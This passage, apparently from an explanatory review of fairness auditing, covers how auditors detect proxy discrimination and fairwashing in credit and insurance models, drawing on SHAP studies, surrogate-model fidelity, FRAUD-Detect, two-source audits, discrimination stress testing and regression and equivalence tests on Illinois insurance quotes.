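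This is compatible with the near-random results of Bilodeau and colleagues, who asked how a model would respond to a change in one input for one person. Blattner and Spiess asked which set of inputs accounts for a pattern across thousands of people, which is closer to what a regulator wants to know about a proxy. But their test required knowing or estimating each borrower's group, which many auditors cannot do. They also did not know the true causes of the disparities, so they could compare the tools but not confirm that any tool had found the most important inputs.

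Grouping related inputs partly answers the objection about unstable rankings. The better tools in the study disagreed more often about complex models than simple ones, but mostly over closely related inputs. For example, one tool might select mortgage payments 30 days late, while another might select those 60 days late. When the researchers combined such inputs into a single "mortgage delinquency" category, the tools agreed about as well as they did on simple models. Grouping also helps when credit is spread across many inputs, because ten small attributions are added into one large one.

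But the auditor has to know which inputs to combine. Blattner and Spiess suggest grouping them by correlation or by meaning. The answers to the lender's two questions are uncorrelated and might concern unrelated subjects, so neither approach would group them.

Identifying the inputs behind a disparity did not make the disparity easy to remove. When the researchers dropped a few of the worst inputs, as companies recommended, fairness did not improve significantly and predictions became much less accurate. Automated searches that included fairness as a criterion during training produced better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy. Blattner and Spiess suggest that this was partly because the searches covered many more inputs. These results are what one would expect if the information behind the disparity was spread across the data.

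Even a good attribution tool depends on the person who reads its output. Kumar and colleagues describe a study by Harmanpreet Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP values represented but still used them to decide whether a model was ready for use. Kumar and colleagues also cite a study in which Samir Passi and Steven Jackson observed managers at a company judge a model useful as soon as they saw its list of important features, because some of the highest-ranked ones matched their intuitions. A proxy such as length of employment could easily pass such a review, because people expect it to matter in lending decisions.

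## Fairwashing: explanations that make an unfair model look fair

So far the SHAP reports have been honest. But the lender often runs the explanation software itself and decides what to send the auditor, and a lender that fears a penalty has a reason to send explanations that make its model look fair. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named this practice in *Fairwashing*. They imagine a company that expects an audit and prepares a surrogate that is fairer than the model it imitates. An auditor who accepts the surrogate assumes that a close imitation of an unfair model must be about as unfair as the original.

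### What a fidelity figure guarantees

Companies usually support a surrogate with its fidelity figure:

fidelity = (number of people for whom the two models agree) / (number of people)

Suppose the lender's model approves 60 of 100 white applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants. A surrogate makes the same decision as the model for all but ten people. It rejects five white applicants whom the model approved and approves five Black applicants whom the model rejected, so it approves 55 white and 45 Black applicants. Its fidelity is 190/200, or 95%, but its approval gap is 10 points, half the model's gap of 20.

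The same calculation works for any two groups of *n* people. Each changed decision moves one group's approval rate by 1/*n*, so narrowing the gap from *g* to *g*′ takes *n*(*g* − *g*′) changes. As a share of all 2*n* people, this is

*n*(*g* − *g*′) / 2*n* = (*g* − *g*′) / 2

The surrogate can therefore reduce the gap while losing at most half as many points of fidelity. It can remove a 20-point gap entirely by losing 10 points of fidelity. The loss is smaller when one group is small, because the surrogate only has to differ from the model on members of that group. If that group is a tenth of all applicants, a surrogate that removes the 20-point gap can have 98% fidelity.

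These figures are for a surrogate that differs from the model on exactly the right people. A short list of rules can't pick out five applicants that precisely and will make other mistakes too, so only experiments can show how much fidelity a real surrogate loses.

If two groups are the same size, a surrogate with fidelity *F* cannot misstate the gap between them by more than 2(1 − *F*), which is 2 percentage points at 99% fidelity and 20 at 90%. If one group is a tenth of the applicants, the error can reach 10 points even at 99% fidelity. An auditor should therefore ask for the fidelity within each group, because overall fidelity is a poor guide to fidelity in a small group.

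### Surrogates that look half as unfair

In 2019, Aïvodji and colleagues experimented on two datasets, one on incomes from the 1994 US census and one on criminal offenders in Florida. The census model had a 13-point gap between men and women among the people whose decisions needed explaining. The researchers found a surrogate with a gap of about 6 points and 91% fidelity. On the Florida data, the model had a racial gap of 17 points and the surrogate had a gap of 8, but the surrogate's fidelity was only 75%, so a careful auditor might reject it.

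A tool that ranks inputs by importance gave different results for the original models and their surrogates. Sex was the second most important input in the census model and the least important in its surrogate. In the Florida case, race ranked fifth in the original model and thirteenth in the surrogate. An auditor who checked the surrogate with an attribution method would have found the results as reassuring as the surrogate itself, because they would have described the surrogate and not the original model.

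The surrogates agreed slightly less well with the original model on people outside the group they were built to explain. This suggested a way to catch a dishonest company, which Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. They added records of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls and of Taiwanese credit card customers, making four datasets, and trained four kinds of model on each. They then looked for surrogates at most half as unfair as the original. When the surrogate was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, fidelity stayed above 92% on the census data, 96% on the marketing data, 81% on the Florida data and 90% on the credit card data. This held for four measures of unfairness.

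Ordinary surrogates of the same type, fitted without any limit on unfairness, had only slightly higher fidelity, so an auditor could not have used fidelity to identify the manipulated ones. The credit card result is the least striking of the four because those models' predictions differed by 3 points or less between men and women, which left little unfairness to hide. The Florida models had gaps of 24 to 28 points, and their surrogates lost more fidelity.

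An auditor might try to catch a tailored explanation by testing it on a second group of people whom the company has never seen. This usually failed, because the surrogate models used as explanations had similar fidelity and fairness gaps on the new group. Only a minority lost much fidelity. Building such a surrogate is an ordinary learning problem with an added fairness requirement, and what a model learns from one sample usually carries over to another from the same population.

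Waiting for the company to update its model did not reliably expose fairwashing either. In one census example, a surrogate that matched a neural network on 95% of people matched three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. Such transfers sometimes failed, but they succeeded often enough that a company might reuse an old explanation for a new model without an auditor noticing. They presumably succeed because models trained on the same data agree about most people.

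### Why a fair-looking explanation is usually available

Aïvodji and colleagues trace the problem to predictive multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. For a surrogate, accuracy means fidelity. In the example with 200 applicants, there are about 22 quadrillion ways to choose the ten people on whom the surrogate and the model disagree. Every choice gives 95% fidelity, but the surrogate's gap can range from 10 to 30 points. Readable rules can produce only a tiny fraction of these combinations, though the experiments suggest that this fraction often includes some with a small gap.

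Multiplicity can also make a proxy disappear from the explanation. If income and postcode are closely related, a rule based on income may give most applicants the same result as a rule based on postcode. The 2021 paper cites work by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who found that a readable model can imitate a complex one with high fidelity while using very different, innocent-looking inputs. For an auditor looking for proxies, this is worse than a halved gap because the surrogate might not use postcode at all.

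An auditor can respond by asking what other surrogates the company could have shown. Using a method that Amanda Coston and others developed, Aïvodji and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest unfairness that a surrogate of a given type could have at each level of fidelity. If the lowest value is near zero, low unfairness in the company's surrogate is hardly evidence that the model is fair. If every high-fidelity surrogate is about as unfair as the model, the company could not have chosen one that made the model look much fairer.

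They found a wider range on the census data than on the Florida data, which matches their finding that fairwashing was easier on the census data. An auditor can also use the range to decide how much fidelity to require. In the example with 200 applicants, raising fidelity from 95% to 99% narrows the range of possible gaps from 10–30 points to 18–22 points.

To calculate the range, the auditor needs the model's decisions for a sample of people and each person's group. The range measures how much opportunity the company had to fairwash, but it cannot show whether the company did so. A wide range casts equal doubt on surrogates from honest and dishonest companies, though an honest company could publish the range with its surrogate.

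### Comparing a surrogate's errors across groups

The surrogate that halved the gap was wrong in opposite directions for the two groups. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) presents FRAUD-Detect, a test for this pattern. The table shows how the test could distinguish two surrogates that each disagree with the lender's model on ten people.

| | Errors spread evenly | Errors that narrow the gap |
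|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 59 of 100 | 55 of 100 |
| Black applicants approved | 41 of 100 | 45 of 100 |
| White approvals changed to rejections | 3 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| White rejections changed to approvals | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Black approvals changed to rejections | 2 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Black rejections changed to approvals | 3 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Fidelity | 95% | 95% |

The surrogate on the left makes each kind of mistake at a rate of 5% in both groups. The one on the right wrongly rejects only white applicants and wrongly approves only Black applicants. FRAUD-Detect calculates these rates for each group and compares them using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It flags the surrogate if the divergence exceeds a threshold.

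The auditor must be able to query the surrogate but does not need access to the lender's model. Applicants who complain can supply their own details and the decisions they received.

On three datasets, the divergence rose as the surrogates' gaps shrank. In one case, halving the gap quadrupled the divergence. A company that knows about the test could still look for a surrogate that will pass. One model trained on the Florida data had a gap of 21.4 points. With a threshold of 0.2, the company could present a high-fidelity surrogate with no gap. With a stricter threshold of 0.1, the fairest surrogate that passed had a gap of 10.7 points, so the company could still hide half the gap.

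Shamsabadi and colleagues also prove that an unfair model always leaves some room for fairwashing. If a surrogate has the same error rates in both groups, then

surrogate's gap = model's gap × (*T* − *F*)

where *T* is the share of the model's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and *F* is the share of the model's rejections that it approves. For the surrogate on the left, this gives 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18 points. Unless the surrogate is perfect, *T* − *F* is less than 1, so even evenly spread errors make the model look fairer than it is.

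The formula holds only if the error rates are equal. A surrogate could show the full 20 points if its mistakes cancelled out within each group, but ordinary fitting doesn't ensure this. Error rates can also differ without any intent to deceive. For example, a surrogate may imitate the model less well for a group with few members in the data, so a flag justifies further investigation but doesn't prove fairwashing.

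An auditor who has each applicant's group and the model's decisions can also calculate the model's 20-point gap without a surrogate. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence about the explanation, which is useful when a lender admits the gap and offers the surrogate's rules as its justification.

### What one applicant can verify

A rejected applicant usually receives an explanation of the decision about her, not a surrogate for the whole model. *The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that gives a false explanation to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it was their white shoes. Someone he refuses can confirm that her shoes are white, but not that he refuses everyone in white shoes.

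They prove that no one can verify a single explanation from a remote service. For any decision about an applicant, half of all possible yes-or-no rules that use only permitted inputs give the same result, because each rule that accepts her has an opposite that rejects her. A company that used a prohibited input can therefore explain one of these rules instead of its own. The explanation will fit everything the applicant knows, and an honest company could have sent her the same one.

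People who compare their cases may find a contradiction, meaning two applicants who match on every permitted input but receive different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan prove that such a pair exists if and only if the model's decisions depend on a prohibited input. To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 neural networks on German credit records. They then took real customers' profiles and replaced four sensitive details, including age and sex, with those of another real customer. Only 4.25% of these swaps changed the decision. When they swapped only sex and marital status, which the dataset records as one attribute, 0.27% did.

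An auditor would need just over 100 independent pairs for a 99% chance of finding a contradiction at the higher rate, and about 1,700 at the lower rate. A regulator with query access could test either number of pairs in seconds, but a rejected applicant could not, and the company can limit how many queries it answers.

This test would not expose the lender that deleted race, because its model always gives the same decision to two people with the same permitted inputs.

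### Choosing among true explanations

A company may be able to make an unfair model look fair without inventing an explanation, by choosing among several true ones. A counterfactual explanation tells an applicant what change would have reversed the decision. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a woman whose lender tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change the fewest details, so by its own rule it should have given her the second explanation.

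The researchers call an explanation cherry-picked if another available explanation ranks higher by the criterion the provider actually adopted. An auditor can check this most easily when the company discloses its code, settings and criterion. In a test on census data, the researchers simulated a provider that secretly avoided explanations involving sex, relationship or marital status. When the stated criterion was closeness to the person's own details, rerunning the procedure for ten people was enough to detect the cherry-picking. When the criterion was the number of details changed, the auditor found no evidence in the first ten cases and found it in only 8 of the first 100. A provider could also wait to see the possible explanations and then announce a criterion that favours the one it wants.

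Detection is harder when the company leaves out part of the procedure, such as the seeds that fix a program's random choices. One comparison used 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that avoided sensitive details and one free to use them. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them produced explanations with fewer changes on average. An auditor therefore can't assume selective explanations will score worse on the usual measures of quality.

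An auditor who has only the explanations can do very little. One exception is when the company claims to use a model too simple to have produced them. For example, if a lender says its model adds up weighted inputs, explanations showing that a higher income helps women and harms men would contradict that claim.

Even if an auditor can reproduce an explanation, the company may have generated others and discarded them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the method, criterion and seeds in advance, ideally through an industry-wide standard. This would remove much of a company's freedom to choose between explanations, and it looks more promising than trying to detect the choice afterwards. For example, if a different postcode was the smallest change that would have reversed a lender's decision, the lender could no longer leave postcode out of its explanation.

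### Checking the audit interface against a second source

All these checks depend on the auditor seeing how the model really behaves. As Hinns and colleagues recount, Dylan Slack and others showed in 2020 that LIME and SHAP reports can look innocuous while a model's decisions depend on race. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reproduces such an attack and tests AXE, a measure of explanation quality, which always scored the correct explanations above the manipulated ones. But those tests compared explanations with one another, and an auditor often has only the company's explanations.

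A company could go further and give the auditor access to a fairer model than the one it uses on customers. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface cannot detect the substitution. The company sees the queries and knows how the auditor will measure fairness, so it can return answers that pass whenever such answers exist. If none exist, the audit would fail an honest company too. Sending more queries does not help, because they all go to the same substitute model.

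They propose a two-source audit, in which the auditor compares the interface's answers with independent evidence of how the company treats real users, such as the decisions a lender's applicants actually received. The idea has some practical support, since researchers found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what its users saw. These discrepancies don't prove deceit, but an auditor using only the official interface would have missed them.

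The two sources rarely match perfectly. For instance, a hiring company's audit interface might record each applicant's sex, while its public website accepts only a CV. The auditor would have to guess sex from first names, and some wrong guesses would look like inconsistencies. The audit therefore compares the actual number of mismatches with the number that such errors would produce for an honest company, and flags the company only if the actual number is too high to be a plausible accident.

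Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated this on census data. The simulated company's real model gave women favourable predictions at only 24% of the rate for men, so the company changed enough of the women's results on its audit interface to reach the required 80%. Guessing sex from names was 94.2% accurate, so even an honest company would produce about seven mismatches in 127 comparisons. When the auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, it detected the manipulation 70% of the time. About 340 comparisons were enough to detect it every time, but left fewer queries for estimating the gap itself.

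The auditor must estimate the error rate of name-guessing without the company's help. Otherwise, the company could exaggerate that rate, and mismatches caused by manipulation would look like ordinary errors. The company must also be unable to recognise the auditor when it uses the public website, or it could manipulate both sources.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies what an auditor can detect using prior knowledge, and warns that a company can change its model after a one-time audit. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes defences that hide the audit queries among many others or replace them with cryptographic proofs of fairness. It also considers an auditor who colludes with the company. A second source doesn't protect against this if the colluding auditor is the only one who checks it.

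A two-source audit can establish that the auditor is testing the right model. If that model sorts applicants by race through their postcodes, both sources will show the same decisions, so the company will pass the consistency check. The auditor still has to check whether those decisions rely on a proxy for race.

### Deliberate and accidental fairwashing

An honest company can also give an explanation that makes its model look fairer than it is. The surrogate with evenly spread errors understated the gap by 2 points without anyone intending it. A lender might also fit five surrogates, choose the shortest because it is easiest to read, and happen to submit the same one that a dishonest lender could have chosen for its small gap.

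Shamsabadi and colleagues try to separate the two cases by setting the threshold just above the divergence expected from an honest but imperfect surrogate. This is a reasonable way to decide whom to investigate, but it cannot establish intent, because unusual data may push an honest surrogate over the threshold and a company that fairwashes carefully can stay below it.

Records of how the company produced the explanation would be better evidence. Code that limited the surrogate's racial gap would be hard to explain innocently if the company had presented the surrogate as a faithful account of its model. A log of discarded explanations that all mentioned postcode would also be hard to explain innocently. Regulators would have to require companies to keep such records, since a company that planned to mislead regulators would have little reason to keep them voluntarily.

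The distinction affects what should happen next, because an honest lender can correct its surrogate, while a dishonest one has given a regulator misleading evidence. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues recommend separate verdicts on whether a system is unfair and whether the company manipulated the audit, because they call for different legal responses. A lender might discover that its model sorts applicants by race, which it never intended, and then decide to hide it. Under the CFPB's 2026 reading of federal credit law, the original disparity might be lawful, but the attempt to hide it would be evidence that the lender knew about it.

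## Testing prices and decisions instead of explanations

The two lenders with the two-question model had identical SHAP reports, but an auditor who compared approval rates by race would have told them apart. Gillis and Spiess (2019) argue in *Big Data and Discrimination* that the law should rely more on such comparisons when a machine-learned model sets the price of credit.

Gillis and Spiess start from a series of American cases from around 2008, in which mortgage brokers met borrowers in person and added a discretionary mark-up to the lender's rate. Nobody could prove that a broker had ignored a borrower's race, and nobody could rerun the broker's decision with a different borrower. When an algorithm sets the price, a lender can guarantee that race is not an input, and a regulator can run the pricing rule on as many people as it likes. They think that the guarantee achieves little and that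 the ability to rerun the rule is much more useful.

### What removing inputs achieved in a simulation

Gillis and Spiess tested the guarantee on records of mortgage applications in the Boston area in 1990. The records show whether lenders approved each application but not whether borrowers defaulted, so the researchers simulated defaults at realistic rates. They trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with about fifty variables each, then used it to predict the risk of default for 2,000 others.

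The predicted risks differed between white, Black and Hispanic applicants when race was an input. Removing race left much of the difference. Also removing the ten variables most correlated with race reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

This shows that a gap in prices can remain after columns are deleted. It does not show that the model rebuilt race from the other columns. In the simulated data, race had no effect on default beyond the applicants' other characteristics, so the remaining gap could come from differences in income or debt. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) gives more direct evidence that a model could recover a deleted trait from the same data. Gillis used the other variables to predict whether an applicant was older than the local median and whether the applicant was married. For pairs with one applicant from each group, her predictions ranked the two correctly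 84% of the time for age and 90% for marital status, compared with 50% for guessing.

Removing race from a model's inputs can even widen a racial gap. Suppose that credit scores understate how reliably minority borrowers repay, because rating agencies give less weight to loans from outside mainstream banks. A model given an applicant's race can learn to rely less on the score for those borrowers, but without race it has to treat the same score the same way for everyone.

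Inspecting the finished model did not help much either. Gillis and Spiess drew ten samples from the same population and fitted each with a lasso, a type of regression that keeps only the variables most useful for prediction. The variables kept changed considerably from sample to sample, much as attribution rankings changed when Caraker and colleagues retrained their models. But each racial group's predicted risks looked similar across the versions they compared, so an auditor examining outcomes would have reached much the same conclusion about each version.

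In *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose a statistical test for the inputs themselves, which they say can stop a model from systematically penalising qualified members of protected groups. A lender could apply such a test while designing its model, before it has charged anyone. However, the lender's two yes-or-no questions would pass a test that checks inputs one at a time.

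### Running the rule on a chosen population

Gillis and Spiess propose "discrimination stress testing", modeled on the tests in which American regulators ask banks how they would fare in a hypothetical recession. The regulator applies a lender's pricing rule to a population of its own choosing and compares the prices that different groups would pay. It can do this before the lender uses the rule on customers.

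The lender doesn't need to know anyone's race, as long as the regulator's sample includes that information. The regulator can also run every lender's rule on the same people, so that differences in the results come from the rules and not from who applied. Gillis and Spiess recommend keeping the sample secret so that lenders cannot tune their prices to it. A lender could still submit a fairer rule than the one it uses, so the regulator would also need to check some real customers' prices.

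The choice of population can change the result. When Gillis and Spiess applied one random forest to applicants from the more rural parts of the Boston area, the predicted risks were very similar across racial groups. In Suffolk County, which covers more urban areas, the same model's predictions differed considerably between groups. A regulator worried about a particular city should therefore test the rule on people like its residents.

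### Two regressions

A raw comparison of prices ignores differences in risk, so regulators usually use regression, which estimates how much each factor adds to the price when the others stay fixed. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) sets out two such tests and identifies both in Colorado's draft rules for life insurers.

Conditional demographic parity requires people with the same permitted risk factors to pay the same price on average, whatever their group. The auditor fits

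*P* = *μ* + *βA* + *γ*·*X* + *r*

where *P* is the price, *A* is 1 for members of the protected group and 0 for everyone else, *X* contains the permitted risk factors and *r* is whatever the regression leaves unexplained. The coefficient *β* is the gap that remains after the auditor has allowed for *X*.

The proxy test concerns one suspect factor, *W*. The auditor fits two regressions, the first without the protected attribute and the second with it:

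*P* = *μ* + *φW* + *γ*·*X* + *r*

*P* = *μ*′ + *φ*′*W* + *κA* + *γ*′·*X* + *r*′

If *W* was a proxy for *A*, its coefficient should change when *A* is added to the regression, so the auditor measures the shift *φ* − *φ*′. Suppose an inner-city address adds $100 to the premium in the first regression and $60 in the second. The shift is $40, or 40% of the original coefficient.

It is a standard result in regression that the shift always equals *κ* × *δ*, where *δ* measures how strongly *W* predicts *A* once we know *X*. The shift would be $40 if Black customers paid $80 more than comparable white customers and customers with inner-city addresses were 50 percentage points more likely to be Black, because 80 × 0.5 = 40.

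The formula also shows that if a pricing model never reads race and the auditor's regression includes every input in the right form, *κ* is zero and no coefficient moves, even when the inputs together reconstruct race perfectly. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) make the same point about audits of lenders. If the auditor adjusts for every risk variable, the regression will find no effect of race, while adjusting for too few can overstate or understate discrimination. Both regressions therefore measure what the auditor's chosen factors fail to explain.

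The proxy test on prices also shows less than retraining the model with race added. A factor's coefficient can change because prices differ between groups in some other way, which may be unrelated to how the model uses that factor.

### Why a fixed price breaks the usual standard errors

An auditor with a sample of quotes needs to know how far the estimates might be off. The usual measure is the standard error, which estimates how much a coefficient would vary if the auditor repeated the exercise with a different sample. The textbook formula for the variance, the square of the standard error, is

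*σ̂*²(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

where *X* now stands for the table of all the factors in the regression, including *A*, and *σ̂*² is the average squared residual. It assumes that each residual is random noise of the same typical size for everyone.

Huang and Hooker point out that a pricing algorithm has no such noise. If an auditor submits the same details twice, the insurer returns the same quote. The residuals are the places where the auditor's straight-line model misses the bends in the insurer's formula, and these misses may be larger in some neighbourhoods than others. They recommend an estimator that lets each observation keep its own residual:

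(*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹ (Σ *x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ *r̂*ᵢ²) (*X*ᵀ*X*)⁻¹

Statisticians call this a sandwich estimator and use it when the size of the noise varies across observations. Huang and Hooker use a version called HC3, which divides each squared residual by (1 − *h*ᵢ)², where *h*ᵢ measures how unusual that observation's factors are.

The proxy test has a more serious problem. The variance of the difference between two estimates is

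Var(*φ̂*) + Var(*φ̂*′) − 2Cov(*φ̂*, *φ̂*′)

and standard practice drops the last term, as though the two regressions came from separate samples. In fact both use the same prices, so a sample that happens to push one coefficient up will usually push the other up as well. Someone who weighs a suitcase full and then empty on the same faulty scale can still trust the difference, because the fault affects both readings. Leaving out the last term makes the shift look far less certain than it is, and the test then misses real shifts.

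### Quotes from 34 Illinois insurers

Huang and Hooker applied both tests to car insurance quotes that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2017. The data contain 31,382 quotes from 34 insurers across 923 Illinois postcodes, all for the same imaginary customer: a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents who drives a 2016 Toyota Camry. In the 104 postcodes where at least half the residents are not white, the average premium was $482, compared with $356 elsewhere. Premiums were therefore more than 35% higher in those postcodes, although average losses per insured vehicle were only about 12% higher.

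Their regression controlled for those losses and for whether the postcode was in Chicago. Every insurer still charged more in minority postcodes than in white postcodes with comparable risk. The gap ranged from 9% to 43%, which is $34 to $158 a year at the average premium of $370. The corrected standard errors ranged from 0.69 to 1.78 times the ordinary ones, so no single adjustment would have corrected all the ordinary ones. The correction did not change any conclusion about these gaps, which were large enough to detect with either set of standard errors.

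The proxy test examined the measure of losses, which could be a proxy for race because losses correlate with the racial make-up of an area. Under the usual formula for standard errors, no insurer showed a significant shift in the coefficient. The corrected standard errors were on average 92% smaller, which made all 34 shifts significant. At Farmers Automobile, for example, the coefficient moved by 22.2%, which was about 1.1 standard errors under the usual formula and 12.6 under the corrected one. Huang and Hooker flag an insurer only if the coefficient also moves by more than 10%, a threshold they describe as a judgement, and 16 insurers exceeded it.

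The two sets of results are less independent than they look. In these data, *δ* is practically the same for every insurer because they all quoted for practically the same postcodes. The shift is therefore close to a fixed multiple of the price gap. In the published figures, it is about 0.09 times the gap for all 34 insurers, with both measured on the regression's logarithmic scale. Since every insurer had a clear price gap, a sufficiently precise proxy test was bound to find a shift at every insurer too.

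The 10% threshold adds information, but it could mislead a regulator who used it to rank insurers by how much more they charge in minority postcodes. It compares the shift with the insurer's original coefficient on losses, so an insurer whose prices barely follow losses can exceed the threshold with a small gap. USAA Casualty exceeded it with a gap of $35, while State Farm's main company was below it with a gap of $92.

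Huang and Hooker present the study as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer. The data describe postcodes and do not record individual customers' races. The loss figures cover 2012 to 2014 and combine all insurers, so they may not match the risks a particular company faced in 2017. The insurance industry disputed ProPublica's original analysis partly for this reason. Some of the gap might reflect approved rating factors that outsiders cannot see. Because every quote was for the same schoolteacher, the data could not show whether any personal detail that insurers use, such as credit history, acted as a proxy.

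### Pass, Fail and Insufficient Information

An ordinary significance test suits auditors badly because it checks whether the data rule out a gap of exactly zero. With enough quotes, an insurer will fail over a gap of 50 cents. With very few, an insurer with a gap of $50 may pass, so a pass is not evidence that there is no gap.

Huang and Hooker instead use equivalence testing, which drug regulators adopted to establish that two medicines have the same effect. The auditor first sets a tolerance, *δ*, which in this test is the largest acceptable gap. The test then starts from the assumption that the gap is too large:

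*H*₀: |gap| ≥ *δ*  against  *H*₁: |gap| < *δ*

The auditor calculates a 90% confidence interval for the gap. The verdict is Pass if the whole interval lies within the tolerance and Fail if the whole interval lies outside it. If the interval crosses the boundary, the verdict is Insufficient Information, and the auditor collects more data. With a tolerance of $18, an interval from $8 to $12 is a Pass, and an interval from −$20 to $40 is Insufficient Information. A significance test would flag the first gap but not the second.

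An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the firm, which gives it a reason to supply good data. Under a significance test, a firm benefits from a small or poor sample, because it passes whenever the auditor cannot reach a conclusion. Huang and Hooker also want auditors to fix the tolerance, the permitted factors and the sample before seeing any results, so that neither side can choose them afterwards.

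All 34 insurers failed, but this result depended on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker required the gap to satisfy two limits taken from regulatory practice. One was 5% of the average premium, or $18.51, and every insurer was clearly outside it. The other was a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. Under that limit alone, based on the published intervals, 17 insurers would get a Pass, nine a Fail and eight Insufficient Information. Choosing the right limit requires a judgment about how large an unexplained difference the public should accept, which cannot be made by statistics alone.

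### When race is itself an estimate

When auditors have to infer race, a common method starts with the racial mix of people who share a customer's surname, then adjusts it for the customer's first name and address. Xin and colleagues tested how this method affects audits. They assigned each of 1.85 million registered voters in North Carolina who had reported their own race the average car insurance premium for a standard driver of the same age, sex and postcode.

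Errors in the labels mix the groups. Of the people the method labelled Black, 74% were Black and 22% were white. Of those it labelled white, 11% were Black. The average for each label is therefore a blend of the true groups' averages, weighted by their shares:

average for label *j* = Σ (share of label *j* who belong to group *k*) × (average for group *k*)

By self-reported race, Black drivers' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white drivers'. Blending alone would put the average for people labelled white $0.37 above the true white average and the average for people labelled Black $2.08 above it, so the apparent gap would be $1.71. The table compares this with the gap an auditor would find using the labels.

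| Extra monthly premium compared with white drivers | Self-reported race | Effect of blending alone | Inferred race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black drivers | $2.66 | $1.71 | $3.42 |
| Hispanic drivers | $3.55 | $2.52 | $3.32 |
| Asian drivers | $2.04 | $1.68 | $1.77 |

Inferred race understated the gap for Hispanic and Asian drivers but overstated it by 29% for Black drivers. The method uses addresses, so it tends to assign people the most common race in their neighbourhood. Premiums in these data also depend on neighbourhood, so the method's errors are related to premiums. After Xin and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the gap for Black drivers was still overstated, at $2.27 by inferred race compared with $1.74 by self-reported race.

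This problem is awkward for an auditor who suspects that postcode is a proxy, because postcode helps determine both the price and the race label. A larger sample only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong figure, so an equivalence test could pass an unfair insurer or fail a fair one with high confidence. Xin and colleagues suggest that trusted third parties could hold demographic data and link them to prices without revealing anyone's race to the insurer. A regulator could also avoid the problem by running stress tests on people who have reported their own race.

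### Comparing profits

Coots and colleagues compare the returns a lender earns from different groups, so they don't have to choose which risk factors to control for. They reason that a lender that prices loans accurately for risk should earn about the same return from every group, so a group whose loans earn more has been charged too much for its risk.

The data covered 79,251 three-year loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019, including borrowers' repayments and all the inputs to the platform's risk model. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to women earned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. By this measure, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women, although race and sex were also inferred in this data. The platform's deliberate strategy of seeking higher returns from riskier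 borrowers does not explain these differences, because Black borrowers and men were among the riskier groups.

The platform would not share its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs. Their model overestimated women's risk and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and sex to the inputs corrected both errors, but a lender that did this would break the law.

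That remedy shows that the profit test can miss a lender that uses proxies for race. If race helps to predict default, a lender whose inputs reconstruct race accurately will price each group's risk correctly and earn equal returns across groups, so a better proxy makes the test easier to pass. The test would be better suited to price optimisation. An insurer that charges loyal customers more than their risk warrants should earn more from them, and a regulator could look for that difference without knowing anyone's race.

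### What a price gap leaves open

The lender in the city with the closed factory and the lender whose postcodes separated applicants by race could show the same racial gap in approvals, so the gap alone is not evidence of what either was aiming at. An auditor could tell the lenders apart by comparing applicants with the same employment history, but only if the lenders had recorded that history and the regulator treated it as a permitted factor.

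The list of permitted factors matters just as much when an auditor finds no gap. If the regulator permits postcode, the auditor will compare applicants within each postcode, and a lender that accepts everyone from white postcodes and nobody from Black ones will show no gap. If the regulator permits no factors, an insurer that prices by mileage will appear to discriminate against men because they drive more. In *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) accordingly describe proxy discrimination as different in kind from unequal results between groups. Gillis and Spiess observe that courts have given little guidance on who counts as "similarly situated", and they consider this a question for lawmakers.

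A regression can miss masked proxy use even when its list of permitted factors is well chosen. Suppose an auditor of the bank that masked its lending adds interest in borrowing as a permitted factor. The regression still estimates a single gap for everyone, so the 100-point gap in favour of keen white applicants cancels the 100-point gap against unkeen white applicants, and *β* is still zero.

Testing keen and unkeen applicants separately would reveal the masking. But Huang and Hooker's protocol runs tests within subgroups only after a model fails the overall test, and this bank's model would pass that test.

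## Looking for the proxy inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can examine both which inputs matter to a model and what the model computes from them. For example, the auditor could read the split that separates Black areas from white ones in the decision tree of the bank that masked its lending.

Real models have too many steps for anyone to read one by one, so Datta and colleagues wrote an algorithm that searches a model for proxy use. Proxy use occurs when a step in the model both tracks the protected attribute and influences the output.

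### Checking every step

The algorithm treats a model as a program made of arithmetic and if-then questions, a form that covers decision trees, random forests and linear models. It then works as follows:

1. List every expression in the program, from single questions to whole branches.
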